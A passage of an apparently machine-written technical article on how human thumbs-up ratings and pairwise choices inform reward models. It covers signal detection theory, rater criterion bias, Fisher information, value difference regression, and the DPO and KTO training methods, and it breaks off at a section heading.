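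The close match between single-word and forced-choice accuracy in the last section can't rule out moderate noise. If σ is 0.5 and d′ is 1, the area under the yes-or-no ROC curve is 74%, while the forced choice is right 76% of the time. An experiment with a few dozen people could easily miss this two-point gap.

Cabrera and colleagues developed a different method, in which people see exactly the same image more than once, including the visible random noise added to it. If someone answers differently the second time, the change must have come from inside the person. How often the answers agree therefore gives information that the overall rates don't contain. In simulations, this information and confidence ratings were together enough to recover both kinds of noise, even when the analysis assumed the wrong decision rule. Cabrera and colleagues then applied the method to people looking for a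 faint visual signal.

A company could check whether a rater's criterion shifts by showing the rater some responses twice. But the rater might recognise a response and repeat the earlier label, which would make the criterion look steadier than it is. And if the two labels differed, the company couldn't tell from thumbs up and thumbs down alone whether the criterion or the rater's impression of the response had changed.

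For memory of single words, the small estimates of the noise seem more convincing, because the large one depends so much on fixed criteria. The noise could still be large when people judge chatbots, since raters have to set their own standard for "Is this response good enough?", whereas "Have you seen this word before?" has a correct answer to aim for.

### When the worse response gets more approvals

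Noise makes two responses look more alike, but it leaves them in the right order on average. Stable differences between raters can reverse the order. Suppose half of a company's raters are strict, with c = 1.5, and half are very lenient, with c = −0.5. They would approve the two bread responses at these rates:

| | Strict raters | Lenient raters |
|---|---|---|
| Better response (yeast, μ = 1) | 31% | 93% |
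| Worse response (flour, μ = 0) | 7% | 69% |

Both strict and lenient raters approve the yeast response, which is the better one, more often than the flour response. But if only strict raters see the yeast response and only lenient raters see the flour response, the yeast response gets 31% approval and the flour response gets 69%. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

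The algebra shows when this happens. If response A meets raters with criterion c_A and response B meets raters with criterion c_B, then

z(approval of A) − z(approval of B) = (μ_A − μ_B) − (c_A − c_B)

The criterion differs between the two sides, so it no longer cancels. Here the result is 1 − 2 = −1, so the yeast response appears worse by 1 when it is actually better by 1. Collecting more labels from the same groups makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it, and training a reward model on those labels would push it to score the flour response higher.

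The order can reverse even when both responses have some strict raters. If 60% of the yeast response's raters are strict and 40% of the flour response's are, the yeast response still leads by 56% to 44%, but the order reverses when those shares reach about 69% and 31%.

Now let the company assign raters at random, so that each response gets strict and lenient raters in equal numbers on average. The yeast response gets 62% approval and the flour response 38%. The order is right, though the gap corresponds to a d′ of 0.62 instead of 1. Random assignment has turned the difference between raters into noise. If the raters' criteria follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the combined labels have an effective sensitivity of

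d′(effective) = d′/√(1 + σ² + τ²)

With τ = 1 and no other criterion noise, this is 0.71. The two groups in the example have the same spread but do slightly worse, because every rater is at one extreme or the other.

Random assignment balances strict and lenient raters only on average, so a thousand labels from a handful of people can mislead more than a hundred labels from a hundred people. Suppose the company picks one rater at random for each response and collects many independent labels from each rater. There is a one-in-four chance that the yeast response gets a strict rater and the flour response a lenient one, which reverses the order. With ten random raters per response, the chance that the mix is uneven enough to reverse the order is about 6%, and with fifty it is practically zero.

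Drift within one rater can distort approvals in the same way. Suppose a rater's criterion rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 over a working day. If the rater judges the flour response first thing in the morning and the yeast response last thing in the evening, each has a 31% chance of approval, so the drift hides the whole difference in quality. If the company shuffles the responses throughout the day, the yeast response gets 50% approval and the flour response 17%, for an effective d′ of 0.96, and the drift hides only 4% of the difference.

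Different responses can easily end up being judged by different raters, or by different standards, without anyone intending it. A company might send medical questions to doctors and recipes to everyone else, or test one version of a model in March and the next in June. The approval rate in June may then differ from the one in March because the model changed, because the raters changed, or because the same raters now expect more. If each rater labels both versions, stable differences between raters no longer affect the comparison, and showing the responses in random order removes most of the effect of drift in the raters' standards.

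Neither precaution helps if the criterion depends on the material. Brady and colleagues describe someone who expects to remember boats better than cars, and so needs a stronger feeling of familiarity to call a boat "old". This person will recognise fewer boats than someone with equally good memory who treats both alike. Similarly, raters might demand more of a response about chest pain than of one about bread. If every rater does this, reassigning raters doesn't help, and the responses about chest pain get fewer approvals than equally good ones about bread. A forced choice between two responses about chest pain avoids the problem because the higher standard applies to both.

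### Why d′ can favour the wrong rater

Comparing raters by d′ can be unfair, even though d′ cancels a fixed criterion. Suppose a company gives its raters a set of programs, some of which pass their tests and some of which fail. It counts approvals of working programs as hits and approvals of broken ones as false alarms, then computes d′ for each rater and keeps those with the highest d′. Tim and John, the invented participants from the last section, illustrate the problem.

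Tim has the better memory but is readier to say "old", and John gets the higher d′, 1.88 against 1.28. To build the example, Brady and colleagues sorted each man's memories into six levels of strength. They could then work out how Tim would have answered with any of five criteria, and the d′ for each follows from the counts, out of 1,000 old and 1,000 new objects:

| Weakest memory that Tim calls "old" | Old objects called "old" | New objects called "old" | d′ |
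|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely strong | 200 | 25 | 1.12 |
| Very strong | 700 | 50 | 2.17 |
| Fairly strong | 850 | 100 | 2.32 |
| Fairly weak (his actual criterion) | 900 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Very weak | 950 | 750 | 0.97 |

Tim's memory is the same in every row, but his d′ ranges from 0.97 to 2.32. It is higher than John's 1.88 with two of the criteria, but with the other three Tim seems to have the worse memory.

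The measure d′ assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, and that assumption fails here. Allowing unequal widths wouldn't account for Tim's data, because a plot of z(H) against z(F) would still be a straight line, and his five points bend sharply.

A single pair of rates isn't enough to detect this, because it is one point and many different ROC curves pass through it. Brady and colleagues ask how many old objects Tim would have recognised if he had made as few false alarms as John. Every formula that combines one hit rate with one false-alarm rate has to assume a shape for the curve to answer that question. Even simpler measures make assumptions, such as the percentage of correct answers, which treats memory as all or nothing, with no weak memories in between.

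Tim and John are invented, but Brady and colleagues based their numbers on a real memory task. They also collected ROC curves from several published experiments. The d′ measure assumes that these curves are symmetric. Most were at least somewhat asymmetric, and the amount varied between experiments, so no single correction would work for all of them.

The same failure can reverse the order of two responses even when one steady rater judges both. The joke from the last section has a mean quality of 1 and an error with standard deviation 2, while a plain response has a mean of 0 and the usual error of 1. A strict rater with c = 1.5 approves the joke 40% of the time and the plain response 7%. A very lenient rater with c = −1.5 approves the joke 89% of the time and the plain response 93%, because the joke's larger error puts it below the criterion more often. In a forced choice, both raters would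 usually pick the joke.

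## How much information an approval and a choice carry

A forced choice takes more effort than an approval because the rater has to read two responses to produce one label. With the same reading, the rater could have approved or rejected each response separately. Under ideal conditions, one choice and two approvals carry the same amount of information about which of two similar responses is better. The approvals carry less when the rater's standard for approval is too strict or too lenient, or keeps changing. But they also show whether each response is good enough for the rater, which a choice can't.

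### The one-bit ceiling

Information theory measures the information in a label by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If a share p of the labels are approvals, one label removes on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Information theorists call this quantity the entropy of the label. It reaches its maximum of one bit when half the labels are approvals. If 90% are approvals, the ceiling drops to 0.47 bits, because anyone could have guessed most of the labels in advance. At 97.7% it is only 0.16 bits. The same ceilings apply if 90% or 97.7% of the labels are rejections. Choices between two responses from the same model largely avoid this problem. If the company shuffles the order, the rater picks the left-hand response about half the time, so the ceiling stays at one bit.

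A label's entropy limits how much information it can carry about quality, but high entropy doesn't guarantee any. A rater who tosses a coin instead of reading the responses produces labels with a full bit of entropy that are unrelated to quality. The information a label carries about quality is its entropy minus the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the company already knew the quality.

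Suppose a response is equally likely to be as good as the yeast response (μ = 1) or the flour response (μ = 0), and the company doesn't know which. The lenient rater from the bread example (c = 0.5) approves half of such responses, so the ceiling is one bit. But this rater approves only 69% of the good kind and 31% of the bad kind, so even if the company knew which kind it had, it would still have 0.89 bits of uncertainty about the label. One approval rating therefore carries only the remaining 0.11 bits about quality. For the strict rater (c = 1.5), the ceiling is 0.70 bits, and a rating carries 0.07 bits about quality.

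### How precisely approvals measure quality

The figures in bits depend on which qualities the company considered possible beforehand. Fisher information, which measures how precisely labels can determine an unknown number such as μ, avoids this dependence. If each label carries Fisher information I, the best estimate from a large number n of labels has a standard error of about 1/√(nI). If each label carried twice the information, half as many labels would therefore give the same precision.

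For approvals, the formula follows from asking how an error in the approval rate turns into an error in μ. Assume for now that the company knows c. Among n labels, the share of approvals varies around p = Φ(μ − c) with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small increase in μ raises p by φ(μ − c) times that increase, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. To convert an error in the approval rate into an error in μ, divide it by φ(μ − c). The variance of the estimate is then p(1 − p)/(nφ(μ − c)²). Fisher information is the reciprocal of this variance for a single label:

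I = φ(μ − c)² / [Φ(μ − c)(1 − Φ(μ − c))]

The table shows how it falls as the response moves away from the criterion. Quality is in units of the rater's perceptual error, as before.

| Distance of μ above c | Approval rate | Ceiling in bits | Fisher information | Approvals needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 228 |
| 1.28 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 292 |
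| 2 | 97.7% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 763 |

Lopsided approval rates have the advantage of varying less from sample to sample, but they also hardly respond to changes in quality, which matters more. If a response two units above the criterion improves by a tenth of a unit, its approval rate rises from 97.7% to 98.2%. The same improvement in a response at the criterion raises the rate from 50% to 54%.

Engineers face the same problem when a sensor can send only one bit per reading. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, derive the formula above for a sensor that reports whether each reading is below a fixed cut-off. A full reading carries Fisher information of 1 in these units, so even the best cut-off loses 36% of it, and the engineer needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many readings to make up for the loss. Kipnis and Duchi prove that no one-bit scheme can do better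 in the long run, even if each bit depends on all the earlier ones. They also show that adjusting the cut-off once, based on a rough first estimate, is enough to reach this limit.

A company can't adjust a rater's criterion so directly, but it can change the question. *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) compares "Was this experience above average" with "Was this experience the worst you've ever had?" Far more people would answer the second question favourably, whatever their experience had been. Garg and Johari argue that vague thumbs questions are a slow way to rank items because they attract mostly positive ratings.

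The best approval rate depends on what the ratings are for. In one of Garg and Johari's examples, the best of three items gets 50% approval and the worst gets 10%. If the middle item gets 49%, it takes only a few ratings to distinguish it from the worst item but a great many to distinguish it from the best. When all three matter equally, the ideal rate for the middle item is about 28%, slightly below the halfway point of 30% because approval rates vary less near zero. A platform that mainly wants to find its worst sellers should ask a question on which the better half all get at least 80% approval. The ratings then separate the bad sellers well, though they hardly distinguish the good ones from one another.

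### One choice against two approvals

Write δ for the difference μ_A − μ_B. The chance that A wins a forced choice is Φ(δ/√2), so a small increase in δ raises it by φ(δ/√2)/√2 times that increase. The same steps as before give

I(choice) = ½ × φ(δ/√2)² / [Φ(δ/√2)(1 − Φ(δ/√2))]

When the responses are almost equally good, this is half of 0.64, or 0.32.

Now suppose the rater approves or rejects each response separately, with a criterion exactly at the two responses' shared level of quality. Each label carries 2/π of information about that response's quality (the 0.64 in the table), so each estimate of quality has a variance of π/2 per label. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the estimated difference has a variance of π. The two labels together therefore carry 1/π, or 0.32, about the difference, exactly as much as the choice does.

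Two separate approvals can carry as much information about the difference between two responses as a forced choice, even though they often produce ties and order a pair correctly less often. When two equally good responses are exactly at the criterion, half of all pairs get the same label twice and give no information about which response is better. Each of the other pairs carries information of 0.64 about the difference, twice as much as a choice, because one impression was above the criterion and the other below it. The average over all pairs is therefore 0.32, the same as for a choice.

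The result is nearly the same for the bread responses, which are a whole unit apart. With the criterion halfway between them, two approvals carry 0.201 bits about which response is better, and one choice carries 0.205. The approvals looked much worse earlier because a coin toss decided the ties. A choice is better for a company that has only one pair of labels and must pick a winner, but ties do little harm when the company collects many labels and adds them up.

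Approvals carry less information than a choice when the criterion isn't ideal. The next table shows how much information each carries about the difference between two nearly equal responses. In the rows with a moving criterion, the criterion's average is at the quality of the responses and its standard deviation is 1.

| Labels | Information about the difference |
|---|---|
| One forced choice | 0.32 |
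| Two approvals, criterion fixed at the responses' quality | 0.32 |
| Two approvals, criterion fixed one unit away | 0.22 |
| Two approvals, criterion fixed two units away | 0.07 |
| Two approvals from one rater, criterion differs between raters | 0.24 |
| Two approvals from different raters, criterion differs between raters | 0.16 |
| Two approvals from one rater, criterion moves between labels | 0.16 |

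With a criterion two units away, it takes almost five pairs of approvals to match one choice. A fixed criterion cancels in the comparison, so the company doesn't need to know where it is. Not knowing the criterion matters when it varies between raters or labels. If each rater labels both responses, the company keeps three quarters of the information in a choice. If it randomly assigns a different rater to each response, it keeps only half. If it uses different raters without assigning them randomly, it can rank the responses in the wrong order however many labels it collects, as the last section showed.

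Criterion noise can slightly raise the information in an approval, though not for a rater with a sensible criterion. If the average criterion is two units away from the response, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the information from 0.13 to 0.15, because the criterion sometimes moves close to the response.

Choices also become lopsided when one response is much better. A response that is two units better wins 92% of the time, and a choice then carries only 0.15 of information about the size of the gap, compared with 0.22 for two approvals with the criterion halfway between the responses. But with a pair this uneven, a company usually cares which response is better rather than by how much, and a few labels of either kind are enough to show that.

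All these figures are for impressions whose errors are independent. If half the variance of each error comes from a shared cause, such as the rater's mood, the shared part cancels when the rater compares the two responses, and the information in the choice rises from 0.32 to 0.64.

Vision researchers seem to find the opposite, that a choice carries much less information than a yes-or-no answer. According to *Are you sure?*, a study of visual detection, a forced-choice test needs about twice as many trials as a yes-or-no test to reach a stable threshold. Lesmes and colleagues cite a bigger gap, with yes-or-no thresholds having only 25% to 50% of the standard deviation of forced-choice thresholds for the same number of trials. Standard deviation usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the forced-choice test would need four to sixteen times as many trials to be as precise.

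But one of the two options in these tests is blank, so the experimenter learns about only one stimulus from each choice. In the model, a choice between a very faint flash and a blank carries information of 0.32 about the strength of the flash, while a yes-or-no answer carries up to 0.64. This explains a factor of two, but not the larger factors. When both options are chatbot responses of unknown quality, the fair comparison is one choice against two approval ratings.

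The advantage of yes-or-no answers also depends on accounting for the person's criterion for saying yes, which takes extra trials. *Application of Bayesian Active Learning to the Estimation of Auditory Filter Shapes*, a study of hearing tests, gives the example of a test in which 10% of trials only check for response bias. The average trial can then carry at most 0.9 bits about the hearing threshold.

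### What a choice leaves out

Two approvals can carry up to two bits and a choice only one, yet they are equally good at showing which response is better, because the rest of the information in the approvals concerns the overall level of quality. Tied pairs reveal nothing about the order, but two thumbs up suggest that both responses are good, and two thumbs down that both are bad. When the criterion is at the responses' quality, two approvals carry Fisher information of 1.27 about the pair's average quality relative to the criterion, while a choice carries none.

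The zero follows from the formula for choices, which depends only on μ_A − μ_B. Suppose the yeast and flour responses both got five units worse, so that their mean qualities fell from 1 and 0 to −4 and −5. The yeast response would still win 76% of the time. The lenient rater, who used to approve them 69% and 31% of the time, would now approve practically neither. No number of choices between the two would reveal the decline. (A choice between an old response and a new one would, but it would still not show whether either was acceptable.)

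This matters when a system must either show a response or withhold it. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system selects the one that a reward model scores highest. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that if the reward model was trained only on choices, its scores don't show whether the selected response is acceptable or just the least bad. In their experiments, the number of cases in which the selected response was still not acceptable more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

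Rho and Lee restore the missing level by letting raters reject all the responses. The log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything then show how far it is above or below the rater's threshold for acceptability. Rho and Lee expect this threshold to vary with the prompt, being higher for a factual question than for a creative one. Like approvals, the rejection option therefore measures only μ − c, the level relative to the rater's criterion.

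Whether the overall level of quality is worth knowing depends on the task. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to pick the best few items from a large pool using both thumbs ratings and choices. In its model, ratings reveal the average quality of the pool and choices don't, but the average is irrelevant to this task because raising every item equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The paper reports that an early version of its method rewarded any reduction in uncertainty about quality, so it could favour ratings for information that didn't help the selection.

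How high the two responses in a pair score can matter in training, even when the gap between them is the same. *AIR* (2025), a study of what makes good training data, compared sets of pairs with similar gaps between the chosen and rejected responses but different absolute scores. Models trained on high-scoring pairs, such as 9 against 7, beat models trained on low-scoring pairs, such as 3 against 1, by 9.35 points overall on the study's benchmarks. A developer who saw only the choices couldn't have told the two groups of pairs apart.

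A forced choice also records decisive and indecisive judgments identically, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out. An undecided rater may have been torn between two serious considerations, or may have thought the difference too trivial to matter. If many people judge the same pair, an even split shows that the pair is contested or unclear, but it doesn't show which.

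### Neither label always carries more

So far, approvals have at best matched choices on small differences, though they can be better at showing the exact size of a large one. Choices have revealed nothing about levels. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) prove in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* that neither kind of label is more informative in every situation, even when a developer uses all the information the labels carry. In their setup, a learner sees random numbers from a distribution and tries to estimate its one unknown parameter. An approval shows whether a number's probability density is above a fixed threshold, and a choice shows which of two numbers has the higher density. The labels contain no errors.

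Approvals are more informative than choices when the numbers follow an exponential distribution, which is often used for waiting times. Its density is highest at zero and falls steadily, so the smaller of two numbers always wins the choice, whatever the parameter, and the learner gains nothing from seeing which one won. But the cut-off between approval and rejection does depend on the parameter. If the learner sees 2.1 approved and 2.3 rejected, the cut-off must be between them, and more labels quickly narrow the gap. Two values of the parameter can share the same cut-off, but the learner can then work out which value is right from the numbers themselves.

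Jourdan and Flammarion give an example in which choices are more informative. They draw numbers from a bell curve cut off at −1 and 1, with an unknown centre between −½ and ½. They set the approval threshold so low that every number is approved, so the approvals carry no information. The choices are still useful because the number closer to the centre is always chosen. If 0.1 is chosen over 0.5, the centre must be below their midpoint of 0.3. Each choice places the centre on one side of a midpoint, and with n pairs the range of possible centres shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Without the choices, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred times as much data would therefore reduce the error about a hundredfold with choices and tenfold without them.

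Approvals can also fail when the labels vary. Jourdan and Flammarion construct another case in which positive numbers always get an approval and negative ones never do. The learner can already see whether a number is positive, so the labels add no information.

Both situations have counterparts in chatbot ratings. If all raters prefer the shorter of two correct answers, their choices between a 100-word answer and a 300-word one are predictable, while their approvals would show how much length they tolerate. If a rater approves everything, the approvals carry no information, but the rater may still choose well between two responses. The fast 1/n rates, however, require labels without errors, because only then can a single label permanently rule out part of the range. Human raters give noisy labels, and with those the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n again. The proof therefore shows that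 neither kind of label is always better, but not which is better for a particular group of raters.

### When a close call isn't close

If 55% of raters choose A over B, a reward model takes the two responses to be almost equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that the raters may instead have missed a large difference. Perhaps B contains a fluent but false claim that would take ten minutes to check. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", and models both by writing the log-odds of choosing A as

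η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after careful thought, β is the attention that the rater pays to it, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the left-hand response or a familiar format. With no default tendency, Δ = 0.2 and β = 1 give a 55% chance of choosing A. So do Δ = 4 and β = 0.05. An attentive rater would choose A 98% of the time in the pair with the hidden difference.

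If attention is zero, the choice is a coin toss, which has the maximum entropy of one bit but carries no information about quality. When η and β are known, the Fisher information about Δ is β² times q(1 − q), where q is the chance of choosing A. Halving a rater's attention to a hard comparison therefore cuts the information to about a quarter. Xing also derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which response is better. In the example with the hidden difference, keeping the risk of a wrong verdict to 5% takes more than 80 inattentive choices but only one attentive choice.

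The choices depend only on the product βΔ, so if β is unknown, we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the difference Δ is small or is larger but masked by a low β, however many labels we collect. A forced choice removes the criterion as an unknown, but it does not remove β.

Uneven attention can even lead a model to rank the wrong response first. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. A might beat both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model, which must give each response a single score, ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises B's score above A's.

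Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. The test used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, excluding ties. If a Bradley–Terry model were right, the log-odds of each model beating the next would add up to zero around any loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds didn't fit this pattern. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

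The misfit is real but small, about 0.003 bits per vote. It may also have other explanations. The votes combine many people and many kinds of question, and Xing acknowledges that this mixing alone can create loops. The estimated excess was largest for coding questions, which may take more attention to judge, but this is only weak evidence.

A rater who misses a false claim when comparing two responses can just as easily miss it when approving one, so inattention is no reason to go back to approvals. Recording something besides the label is a more promising remedy. In a separate analysis of a perceptual task, Xing finds that response times and eye movements can add information that the choices lack.

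## Training a model on approvals with an unknown criterion

The simplest way to train a language model on approvals is to count a thumbs up as a reward of 1 and a thumbs down as a reward of 0. The average reward of a response is then its approval rate, Φ(μ − c), which depends on the raters' criterion as well as the quality of the response. Raters may be stricter about some prompts than about others, so let c(x) be the criterion they apply to responses to prompt x. Each response to x then has a score of μ − c(x) on the quality scale. The term −c(x) is a prompt-level offset, which shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally.

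### Why an offset can be harmless

A prompt-level offset can't change which response to a prompt scores highest. It doesn't even change the result of standard reward training, in which developers reward a language model for high scores and penalise it for straying from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The model that strikes the best balance writes response y to prompt x with probability

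π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of writing y, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Adding b to the reward of every response multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(b/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities stay as they were.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is only approximately true, because a stricter criterion doesn't lower every approval rate by the same amount. With c = 0.5, the two bread responses get 69% and 31% approval, a gap of 38 percentage points. With c = 1.5, the gap is 24 points. Training favors the better response in both cases, but if β is 0.1, it multiplies that response's odds against the worse one by about 46 in the first case and only about 11 in the second. The model therefore learns less from prompts on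 which raters are very strict or very lenient.

### How an offset misleads a reward model

Offsets do more harm when developers train a reward model on the labels, because the model has to score responses to prompts that no rater has seen. It can't memorise a criterion for every prompt, so its scores depend on features that many responses share. Some of those features may be more common in responses to prompts with a strict criterion.

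Suppose half the prompts are about baking and half about chest pain. Raters are lenient about baking (c = −0.5) and strict about chest pain (c = 1.5). In both topics, a response that names its sources has a quality of 1, and one that doesn't has a quality of 0. The language model names sources in 90% of its responses about chest pain but in only 10% of those about baking. The approval rates are:

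| | Baking | Chest pain | Both topics together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names its sources | 93% | 31% | 37% |
| Doesn't name its sources | 69% | 7% | 63% |

A reward model whose only input is whether a response names its sources would fit the last column. A language model trained on its scores would learn to stop naming sources, even though raters prefer responses that name them in both topics. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier reversal between strict and lenient raters.

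If the reward model also took the topic as an input, it could avoid this mistake by scoring every response about chest pain two units lower. Real reward models take the whole prompt as input, so they can learn many such offsets. But they must learn them from limited data, and a criterion may depend on something that is hard to infer from the prompt, such as how much the user already knows.

If the developer has scores for two responses to the same prompt, an easier remedy is to fit the difference between them. On the quality scale, the baking responses score 1.5 with sources and 0.5 without, and the chest-pain responses score −0.5 and −1.5. Fitting these scores directly gives a weight of −0.6 to naming sources. Fitting the difference within each prompt gives the correct weight of +1, because the difference is 1 in both topics.

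### Fitting scores or fitting differences

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare these two methods in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, where they call them value regression and value difference regression. Their data are prompts, several responses to each prompt, and a numerical score for each response. They assume that the true score is f(x, y) + b(x), where the reward model can represent f, and b can be any function of the prompt. Value regression fits the scores by least squares. Value difference regression fits the difference in score between every pair of responses to the same prompt, so b cancels just as c does in a forced choice.

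Fitting all the differences amounts to subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the predictions before comparing them. A developer can therefore remove an offset without forced choices, as long as the same prompt has more than one scored response. Users who click a thumbs button have often seen only one response.

For a finite list of candidate reward functions, Lee and colleagues prove a limit on each method's error. Only the limit for value regression includes the error that b causes, which no amount of data removes. They also construct a case in which value regression almost certainly leads to worse responses, even with many prompts. In the same case, the chance that value difference regression finds the best responses approaches 1 exponentially fast.

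Differencing adds variance. If 98% of the responses to a prompt name their sources, only about 4% of pairs contain one response that does and one that doesn't, and the other pairs carry no information about the value of naming sources. Each difference also contains the noise of two scores. For reward models that add up weighted features, Lee and colleagues find that neither differencing nor direct fitting always has the better guarantee. Differencing is at a disadvantage when a feature rarely varies among the responses to a prompt, and direct fitting is when a feature of the prompt itself is rare, because it has to estimate that feature's effect too.

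The simulations had 200 prompts with eight responses each. With no offset, value regression chose better responses than value difference regression in all eight simulated problems, however rare the less common type of response was, as long as it occurred. When that type made up 2% of responses, value difference regression overtook value regression as the offset grew.

Lee and colleagues then tested the methods on real text. They collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, had a small Llama model write 1,000 responses to each, and scored the responses with three existing reward models. They used these scores to train simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, then had the scorers select responses to the other 200. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, value difference regression lost significantly less reward than value regression under all three reward models. With 512,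 its losses were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Which method was better depended on the number of scored responses per prompt. This fits the theory, since more responses make it easier to find pairs that differ in a useful way.

These are numerical scores from reward models, so the experiment involves no human criterion. Subtracting one thumbs label from another wouldn't remove c exactly either, because the difference between two approval rates depends on c. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley–Terry training on choices. Their closest evidence comes from mathematical reasoning, where a version that recorded only which of two steps had the higher value led to more correct final answers than value regression did.

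### When choices have no provable advantage

A theoretical comparison can also make choices look better than they are by assuming that they contain less error. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first compares biased ratings with unbiased choices. In its main example, a response with a true reward of r, between 0 and 1, gets an average rating of r². Two responses with true rewards of 0 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0 and 0.01, which are very hard to tell apart. In the worst case, the loss from learning on such ratings shrinks only with the fourth root of their number, so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. With unbiased choices, the loss shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes only four times as many choices.

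Ji and colleagues then give the choices the same bias by replacing r with r² in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a single prompt with two responses, they prove that the number of ratings needed to find the better one is less than σ²/4 times the number of choices, where σ² bounds the noise in a rating. It therefore takes fewer ratings than choices whenever σ² is 4 or less, which is a lot of noise on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that choices had the advantage in their first comparison because they were assumed to have mild bias and noise. They consider that assumption reasonable because choices do well in practice.

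The theorem covers a bias that is the same for every response and never changes their order. A fixed criterion produces this kind of bias, and two approvals at a well-placed fixed criterion already matched one choice in information. The theorem does not cover differences in strictness between prompts or raters. Its choices are also very noisy. Rewards between 0 and 1 enter the logistic curve directly, so a perfect response beats a worthless one only 73% of the time.

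### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Some methods train a language model on human labels without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for pairs of responses. It relies on an implicit reward,

r(x, y) = ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. If training doubles the probability of the yeast response, its implicit reward is ln 2, or 0.69. Write S(u) for the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^−u). For a chosen response with implicit reward r₁ and a rejected one with r₂, the DPO loss is −ln S(β(r₁ − r₂)). It contains only a difference within one prompt, so any offset cancels.

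Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this idea to single responses with a thumbs up or down. The full name, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO assigns each labelled response a value:

after a thumbs up: v = λ_D × S(β(r − z₀))

after a thumbs down: v = λ_U × S(β(z₀ − r))

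Training tries to make these values as large as possible. A thumbs up therefore raises r, the implicit reward, and a thumbs down lowers it. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the value levels off as r moves away from the reference point z₀. The weights λ_D and λ_U say how much desirable and undesirable examples count. (They have nothing to do with the λ of the Bradley–Terry model.)

Because the curve levels off, most of the learning comes from responses whose implicit reward r is close to z₀. The strength of an update is proportional to S(u)(1 − S(u)), where u = β(r − z₀). This is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.045 at u = ±3. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as protection against wrong labels, since a thumbs up for a response with a very low implicit reward may be a mistake. They admit that a model trained with KTO may also learn too little from difficult examples.

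In theory, z₀ is the average implicit reward of the responses that the current model would write, which also measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. Computing it would require generating many new responses, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of examples, pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces the average with zero if it is negative. All examples in the batch share this value, even if one prompt is about bread and another is about chest pain.

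Both weights default to 1. When the numbers of labels are unequal, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, λ_D would be 10 to 15 if λ_U is 1. For tasks such as preventing toxic responses, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight may work better.

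z₀ takes the place of the raters' criterion in the formula but doesn't measure it, although Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret it as the standard against which a person judges a response. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the two models, and the labels affect z₀ only by changing the model during training. Before the first update the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and so is z₀, whether the raters approve 10% of responses or 90%. Removing z₀ lowered scores by 4.0 points on a mathematics test and 3.6 on a reasoning test in the 2024 experiments, which suggests that it helps training. The results don't suggest that z₀ matches the raters' criterion, because the labels in those experiments came from comparisons, which have no criterion.

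Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that choices can't reveal these values. Suppose the better response to a prompt has a reward of 1 and the worse one a reward of 0, with β = 1 and z₀ = 0. In the Bradley–Terry model, the better one wins 73% of the time, and their values are 0.73 and 0.50. Subtracting 2 from both rewards doesn't change the win rate or the best model, but it lowers the values to 0.27 and 0.12. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO beat DPO by more in human evaluations than in automated ones.

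The theorem supports using approvals only if the absolute level of the rewards matters. A forced choice doesn't record the drop of 2, which is important if the responses were worse but only a nuisance if the raters were stricter. The theorem also assumes that z₀ stays fixed when the rewards shift. If z₀ also fell by 2 for that prompt, the values wouldn't change. In practice, KTO uses one z₀ for the whole batch, so it can't adjust z₀ to a single prompt.

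### Binary Classifier Optimization

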